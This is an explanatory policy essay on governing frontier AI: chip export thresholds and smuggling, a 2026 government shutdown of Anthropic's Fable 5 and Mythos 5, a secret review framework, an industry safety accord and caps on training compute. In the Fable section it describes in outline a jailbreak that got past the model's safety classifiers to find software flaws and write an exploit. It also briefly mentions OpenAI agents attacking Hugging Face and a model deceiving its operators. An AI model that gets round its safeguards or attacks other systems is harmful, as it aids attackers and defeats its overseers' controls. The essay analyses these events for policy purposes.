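A ban on use adds least protection against terrorists who want to make a pathogen. Making one is already a crime, and someone prepared to kill thousands of people will not be deterred by another offence. A ban on use also cannot stop a developer from unintentionally training a model that deceives its operators. To prevent either harm, governments have to act earlier, on the model, the company that builds it or the computing it needs.

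## Do export controls on chips work without measuring the risk of models?

Frontier models need far more computing power than ordinary chips can supply, and American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the chips that are powerful enough. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful of these chips to China. To apply this rule, officials have to know what a chip can do and where it is going, but they don't have to test any model.

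U.S. export controls on chips are meant to limit China's development of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls. AI models can help with all of these, and developers train the best models on advanced chips. The controls therefore treat access to chips as a proxy for model capability, and model capability as a proxy for military power. But a Chinese company could still build a very capable model even if the controls kept chips out of China, and holding back Chinese models might not make a catastrophe any less likely.

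### Two numbers from a data sheet

The rules rate a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Data sheets count each step as two operations, so TPP is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the numbers the chip is processing. Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368. It can do twice as many 8-bit operations, but its TPP is the same because 296 × 8 is also 2,368.

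The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could cut a forbidden chip in half and sell two legal ones. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. Half an A100 would have a TPP of 2,496 but the same density.

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Exporters can ship some chips below these thresholds after notifying the Bureau, unless it objects. These chips have a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

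| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Result under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence |
| Half an A100 (imaginary) | 2,496 | 6.0 | Licence |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19 | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Neither licence nor notice |

Nvidia's H20 has a total processing performance of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Chips above 1,600 must also have a performance density below 3.2 to avoid the controls, and the H20's is 2.9. Nvidia almost certainly designed the chip to stay under both limits.

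### How the line moved

The first threshold, set in 2022, was easier to get around. It covered a chip only if it was fast at arithmetic and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed that connection to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the arithmetic speed the same, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

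A year later the Bureau dropped the connection speed threshold and added one for density, because chips below the old threshold were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. It had consulted its technical advisory committees at length about the new figures. It also had to specify how to count a chip's operations, because companies had found several ways to do it. Maintaining the thresholds therefore takes experts, and many of the people who understand chips best work for companies that want to sell them.

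TPP also takes no account of memory. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, which matters a great deal when a trained model is answering users. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 and comparable chips needed a licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Export licensing requirement in US order on NVIDIA Corporation's H20 integrated circuits*. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* describes how the government let sales of the same chip resume three months later, after intense lobbying.

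In December 2025 President Trump went much further, announcing on social media that he would allow sales of the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent surcharge (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China*, 2025). The resulting rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. Officials now judge applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Stronger chips still face a presumption of denial. For each product, the computing power exported to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers.

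An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' specifications. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that foreign-made chips would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States for these tests. Governments don't have tests this dependable for AI models. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200, but it can't determine whether sending H200s to China is wise.

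The Biden administration's broader "diffusion rule" of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule that rescinded it, in force since 19 November, also extended licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies, and for the first time limited how much computing power data centres abroad may rent to Chinese companies.

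### What happened to China's supply of chips

The evidence that the controls restrict China's computing is fairly strong. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency to the export controls, and expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

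The research group Epoch AI estimated the site's computing capacity largely from satellite pictures. Analysts looked for moving fans on the cooling towers to tell which buildings were running, then combined cooling capacity with company disclosures and estimates of chip efficiency. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips in August 2026, up from 19,000 in June 2025.

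The national figures support the evidence from this one site, which might be unrepresentative. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the number of chips each company makes by their performance and finds that Huawei produces roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* seems to imply an even wider gap, since it argues that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would still leave it below half of Nvidia's output, though the two may be comparing different years. In January, eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders had also played down expectations of overtaking the United States.

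This evidence doesn't prove that the controls caused the whole gap, because Nvidia was well ahead before 2022. But the controls do prevent China from closing the gap by buying from Nvidia.

### Why the models are closer than the chips

China's models are much closer to the frontier than its chips are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

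That gap is surprisingly short for a country with so few chips. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer with a twenty-fifth of the leader's computing power would need about three years to reach the leader's present level. The actual gap is much shorter, so something else must be making up most of the difference.

In the newsletter commentary *AI*, Parekh (2026) names three American sources that Chinese developers have drawn on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in nearby countries, and the outputs of American models, which they use to train their own. This last method, distillation, gets around chip controls altogether because the expensive computing has already been done in America. Washington and the American laboratories acted against all three in November 2026. Parekh estimates the American lead at three to six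 months and expects it to grow to nine. If it does, that would be some of the best evidence yet that access to computing affects capability, though it would be hard to tell which of the three restrictions was responsible.

Part of the gap between open and closed models in Raschka's comparison reflects what companies choose to build and publish. Amazon can buy all the chips it can afford, yet its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. Benchmarks also compare finished models. A country with fewer chips may produce one excellent model and still be unable to serve it to as many people, run as many agents or try as many experiments.

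Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls. They might match American models, or they might still be three months behind. The controls probably do slow Chinese progress in capability, but the delay appears to be a matter of months, while the difference in chips is severalfold.

### Does slowing China make a catastrophe less likely?

The effect on catastrophic risk is even less certain. The controls do nothing about American developers. For example, no export rule stops OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face, from buying chips.

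Even in China, enough computing remains for serious work. If all of Horinger could train one model at 40 percent of its peak speed, it would reach the American states' threshold of 10^26 operations in about 36 days. In practice it would take longer, because the chips are in several buildings and many are probably serving customers. But if danger begins at some fixed level of ability, a country with 7 percent of the leader's capacity at its flagship site would still reach that level, only later.

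Once a Chinese developer publishes its weights, the controls also offer little protection against a criminal who downloads them, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. In October Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. That delay helps if software companies use it to find and repair flaws before criminals get the same tools, but otherwise it only postpones the danger.

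The controls could also raise some risks. A developer short of chips may cut back on safety testing before training, and a government that sees the controls as an attempt to hold back its country may be harder to bring into an agreement. But keeping the most capable military AI from a rival for a few years could prevent something terrible. Weighing these possibilities requires a view of what the models can do and who would misuse them, which a chip's TPP doesn't provide. Officials can therefore set a chip threshold without measuring the risk of models, but they need to measure it to decide how strict the threshold should be.

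### Where are the chips, and who is using them?

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang also said Nvidia had complied with the controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

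Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but it and the Justice Department are still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed had blocked some efforts to inspect shipments. If Nvidia can't establish where its own chips went, a small government office will struggle to do so.

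Estimates of chip smuggling are rough. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Smuggling would be one of China's main sources of advanced chips at the top of that range, but a minor one at the bottom.

Inspectors could check for smuggled chips without any new technology. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia bought 10,000 chips and secretly sent 500 of them to China. An inspector who asks to see 60 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the owner lets the inspector in and can't borrow or relabel chips for the inspection.

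Location checks would use a chip's response time as evidence of where it is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. A server in Singapore could send a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer. If the round trip takes no more than 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. The round trip to a chip in Beijing, some 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds, and a smuggler could lengthen that time but not shorten it.

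The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Such checks might also help enforce a cap on training compute. They would be less useful for chips already sold, unless a software update could add the feature. A chip that stops responding to the checks might be in China or just switched off, and a skilled smuggler might extract its secret key and use it to send responses from a machine in Singapore. Even so, a seller could refuse further orders from a customer whose chips repeatedly stop responding, without proving where the chips are.

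Knowing a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying a report in the South China Morning Post, puts the computing that China rents abroad at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. One million is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger. The chips never enter China, so even a perfect location check would show them in a permitted place. The Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained at the hearing that Chinese developers were using American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

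The government's November rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster note that the limit applies across "linked" data centres that work as a unified whole, and that existing operators have 90 days to get a licence. A cluster just under the limit, running at 40 percent of its peak speed, could perform almost 10^25 operations in a year. That is close to the EU's threshold for the most capable models, but only about a tenth of the American states' threshold.

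A Chinese developer could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres. This would work poorly for training one large model but well for serving customers. The developer could also rent through a shell company. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a know-your-customer scheme, like banks' identity checks, to enforce even its existing policies and learn how people evade them.

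The January rule on H200s already requires applicants to list remote users from China and certain other countries, and to verify that a cloud provider will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users. The exporter gets much of this information from the Chinese buyer, and American officials would have trouble checking whether a company in China had copied the weights.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

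Critics warned from the start that Chinese chips would replace the restricted American ones. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's concern about this when the Bureau asked for comments on the 2022 rule. On this view, the controls give Huawei a captive market. Chinese companies that would have bought from Nvidia instead buy Huawei's chips, report their faults and write software for them, until the chips are good enough to sell worldwide and the United States loses both the revenue and its leverage.

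Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and beginning to train new ones. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows.

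One argument against selling Nvidia chips to China is that Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. In September 2026 it shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). If factories are the bottleneck, selling Nvidia chips to China adds to the country's computing power and takes little business from Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that China's own factories could not match the computing power of three million H200s before 2028 or 2029. Under the January rule, Nvidia could export that many only after shipping six million to American customers.

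The controls also cover what Huawei needs to expand, including chip-making equipment and high-bandwidth memory, which the Bureau of Industry and Security added in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, because Nvidia would get about nine times as much computing from each gigabyte of memory.

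Chinese software is a further obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. But cutting off Western chips is also the surest way to make developers fix the software.

Selling China more chips would also probably not persuade it to stop building its own. When Washington allowed H20 sales to China again, China restricted its technology companies from buying the chip, on the grounds that it was too small an improvement over domestic ones, according to Tom's Hardware. China seems to want self-sufficiency whatever American policy is, and to accept foreign chips mainly where it can't yet meet the need itself.

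For the next two years or so, the reply looks stronger than the objection, because a captive market can't help Huawei much while it lacks the memory and machinery to serve it. Over a decade the critics may well be right, because guaranteed sales and high prices pay for factories. Export controls are therefore likely to become less effective over time, and officials can track this by counting chips, memory and data centres, as Epoch AI does.

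## What happened when the US government restricted AI models in 2026?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Within hours, nobody could use either model. Export controls on AI had until then dealt almost entirely with chips, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced them on access to an AI model. The department lifted the controls on the two models eighteen days later. It had published no standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to sell, either before it imposed the controls or when it lifted them.

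### A voluntary review

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to prepare a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmark would include a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. The order stated that nothing in that section of its text authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

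The trigger was therefore an evaluation that officials still had to build. It covered only hacking, so a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking might not have qualified. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme also leaves gaps if major developers don't take part or the review is too short to find the risks.

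### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, one week into the agencies' 60 days. Both used the same underlying model. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, but Anthropic warned that somebody probably would.

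Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how they used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, says officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

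The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

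### How serious was the bypass?

Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic disagreed after giving the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If Anthropic is right, attackers could still get the same capabilities from other models after Fable was withdrawn.

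Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could have checked it over the weekend by putting the same prompts to rival models. Comparing a model with what attackers already have is one of the few evaluations that don't require a theory of catastrophic risk.

Fable had the abilities of Mythos behind a set of filters, and the government's more serious worry was probably what else might get through them. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A leak three days after the launch could reasonably make officials suspect a bigger one.

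But a narrow bypass is weak evidence of a broad one, because safeguards across the industry have narrow bypasses. Suppose testers find a narrow bypass in every model with badly broken safeguards and in 95 percent of models with otherwise sound safeguards. An official who initially saw a 10 percent chance that Fable's safeguards were badly broken should raise that estimate to only about 10.5 percent after testers find a narrow bypass in Fable.

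### What ended the controls

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent the Commerce Department a letter with twelve questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all against the same standard, and what criteria it would use to lift the restriction.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the risks of a product reaching someone who should not have it, and that he had found the safeguards appropriate. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials had worried that one of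 Anthropic's partners, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider, was too closely linked to China. A list of approved customers can address that worry without any test of the model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

Fable stayed restricted for four more days. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The controls ended on 30 June, and the public could use Fable again the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick publicly explained the decision by saying two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

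So there was some technical evidence, but it is unclear how much it mattered compared with the promises. The evidence was also narrow, because the new classifier nearly closed one known gap in the safeguards but the model's abilities had not changed. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of getting past the classifier, and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, however, and Anthropic monitors for them. It also says that what gets through may be too vague to help an attacker.

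Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the safeguards in place when the letter arrived and the new ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this summary is accurate, the assessment by the government's own testers complicates the case for the order.

### OpenAI gets a request instead

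OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but that day it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes OpenAI as saying it did this at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

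This time the government did not use export controls, and it probably didn't need to. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the executive order's process. S&P Global (2026) reports that he was answering a congressman who doubted that the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily.

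The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the executive order established a preapproval process that was voluntary in name only. This fits what happened to GPT-5.6, when the developer asked to release the model, officials decided who could have it and when, and the developer obeyed. In effect, officials were licensing each model without the public criteria that licensing proposals usually include.

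### Is using a model an export?

The June order was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, with no public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese customers, but a letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

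The legal provisions the letter cited were a poor fit for its restrictions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter applied to Canadians and Danes too, and it did not identify any military-intelligence use. It also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that goes with that power. Kessler told the House committee that no interagency review was required.

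A harder question is whether Anthropic had exported anything. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. Giving such a person a model's weights would probably count. But Fable's users only sent prompts and got answers. They never saw the code or the weights, and the weights stayed on the company's servers. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it said that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that many members doubted existing law went that far.

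The government could argue that access to a model gives away its technology, because rivals can use the model's answers to train their own. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the deemed-export rule exempts the object code of ordinary software, the form that computers run, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code.

The government could also argue that some of a model's answers are controlled technology, since export rules cover information needed to develop or use restricted items such as hacking tools. Rozenshtein finds this arguable, but it would justify blocking only the dangerous answers, unless Anthropic's filters could not block them reliably. Only then would it justify a ban on all foreign access. A judge who accepted the theory would therefore have to decide how well the filters worked, a technical question the letter did not address.

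On 23 June, Legion Legaltech sued the government in federal court in Washington. It argued that using a hosted model is not a release of technology, and that the model's answers are the kind of informational materials Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may have little left to decide, and the next developer may face the same legal uncertainty.

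### The order at each stage

| Stage | What happened | Did it require AI testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A report that researchers had got round Fable's safeguards | Yes, and no published standard defined a serious bypass |
| Duty | No access for foreign nationals without a licence | No, but it required a check on nationality that Anthropic lacked |
| Check | Officials could see whether the models still answered | No |
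| Consequence | Civil and criminal penalties | No |
| End | "Until further notice", with no date or criteria | Partly, alongside a customer list and promises |

The three middle stages were very effective at stopping people from using the models. A government can get a hosted model withdrawn in an evening with a letter and a credible threat, but this would not have worked for a model that people had already downloaded.

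The duty was still poorly aimed. An American criminal could use Amazon's technique as easily as a foreign criminal could, and a foreign security engineer might want Fable for honest work. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the American criminal would have kept access. Because it could not, the order became a general shutdown, which protected against more people but caused far more disruption.

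The trigger needed a measure of severity, and Anthropic admits that the industry has no agreed one. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find the technique?

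The Amazon technique would score low on the first question if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. A shared scale would have given the two sides a specific score to argue about in June. But officials would still have to choose the score at which they withdraw a model, and they should be cautious about a scale written by the companies it would apply to.

### Speed and discretion

The administration first defends its decision on grounds of speed. Writing a public rule takes months, and the government decided Fable was dangerous three days after it went on sale. A Commerce Department spokesman cited the two weeks officials had needed to address their concerns. Kessler denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had driven the decision. "It was based on our evaluation of the risks," he said, naming CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments.

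He also defended discretion, saying he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". This argument has some merit. If officials published a hacking threshold, developers would know how to stay just below it, and officials cannot write a rule for a kind of jailbreak nobody has seen. When the possible loss is very large, restricting a model first and investigating afterwards can also be the less harmful mistake. Even the Center for American Progress, which criticizes the administration at length, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

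Critics reply that, without a standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the government acted for security reasons or out of a grudge. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and the two were still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision entirely arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process and no agreed threshold. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block models, and its chief executive had asked for something similar days earlier. But the company said the government should use that power through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

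The order also hurt defenders. Anthropic had given Mythos to its partners so that they could find flaws before criminals did. The shutdown cut off their access, while attackers could still use every other model. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a security researcher who reviewed Amazon's findings said that Amazon's staff had asked the questions normal defenders ask, and called the response an "own goal". The harm is hard to estimate because it depends on which flaws went unrepaired during those two weeks and whether anyone exploited them.

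The case for acting quickly is good for the first few days but much weaker for the rest of the eighteen days, because the comparison with other models was quick to run and the department could have published the result without revealing the jailbreak. ARI's proposed 72-hour emergency power would have allowed the Friday order but required the government to go to court by Monday to keep it in force.

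### A framework that companies could not photograph

In early August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not publish it. Parts of it have leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither clearly. Open models are exempt. During the 30-day review, a developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it, and log their access. An inspector could check compliance with those duties without testing the model, but deciding which models the duties apply to requires judgement.

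Industry representatives were shown the final text at a meeting where they could not scan or photograph it, and have since had to rely largely on memory, according to sources cited in Axios' second *Scoop* (2026). The text had no process for reporting incidents to the public, although the attack on Hugging Face had happened only weeks before. Companies outside the meeting knew even less. One criticism is that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

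Secrecy makes some sense for the hacking benchmark, which the executive order says must be classified, but much less for the review procedure. A developer gains nothing dangerous from knowing how long a review lasts, who conducts it or how to appeal, and a clear rule loses most of its advantage if the people who must follow it cannot read it. On 9 September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president to publish the framework. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered.

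### Promises with dates

On 29 September the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX publicly signed a nonbinding agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight. A company sets up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and to keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team confirms that the controls work, an outside auditor assesses them independently, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

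The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced some after its AI task force met the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

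Anyone with access to the contracts and minutes can check whether a company has met these deadlines. But the auditors are due a month before the standards they will audit against, and each company sets its own standards, so a cautious company may be audited against stricter ones than a careless company. New York City's bias audits had a similar problem at first. The accord also calls for auditors to assess whether controls on a model's alignment are working, which nobody can yet do reliably, and it sets no date for them to finish.

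No law penalises a company that misses a deadline. The administration could still send the company a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, since neither the accord nor the executive order limits that power or specifies what evidence the administration should have before using it.

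## Can a cap on training compute be enforced without special hardware?

The Commerce Department acted on Fable after Anthropic had trained it and put it on sale. A cap on training compute would apply earlier, by forbidding anyone to use more than a set number of operations to train a model. Officials would not have to judge whether a model is dangerous, and a published limit would leave them little room to favour one company over another. But they would have to find out how many operations a training run used, and the developer has a reason to understate the number.

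The compute figures already in law, 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois, are thresholds that trigger duties but do not forbid anything. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the EU figure to matter more than its status as a legal presumption suggests, because it is the only clear cutoff regulators have. A badly placed threshold leads to a needless report or misses a model that warranted one, whereas a badly placed cap forbids a useful model or permits a catastrophic one. Caps on training compute have only been proposed so far, so the evidence about them consists of designs and calculations.

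The basic calculation is simple. If $N$ chips each perform $s$ operations a second at peak, and the run achieves a fraction $u$ of that peak for $t$ seconds, the training compute is

$$C = N \times s \times u \times t$$

Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at peak. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of that rate reaches 10^26 operations in about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 290 days.

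### Two caps a thousandfold apart

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes hard limits of 10^27 operations on the total computing that goes into a model's output and 10^20 operations a second on the speed of any AI system. Developers would report totals above 10^25 operations, at first through quarterly good-faith estimates and later with cryptographic proof. Aguirre calls compute a very imperfect proxy for capability and thinks a cap would have to be quite low to prevent every system that could cause serious harm. He intends his cap mainly as a backstop against a runaway to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and proposes strict liability and licensing to address dangers from systems below the cap.

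The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the race to superintelligence, sets its limit a thousand times lower. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Some published models have already exceeded it, including DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 operations. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Any hardware with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up beneficial AI and that the political will for it does not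 exist.

How hard a cap is to enforce depends largely on its level. Somebody trying to break it secretly would probably use as few chips as possible and train for longer. The table shows how many H100s, running at 40 percent of peak performance, would reach each level in a year, and how much power they would draw if each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling.

| Training compute | Where the figure comes from | Chips needed for a one-year run | Power |
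|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues' ban | 80 | 0.12 megawatts |
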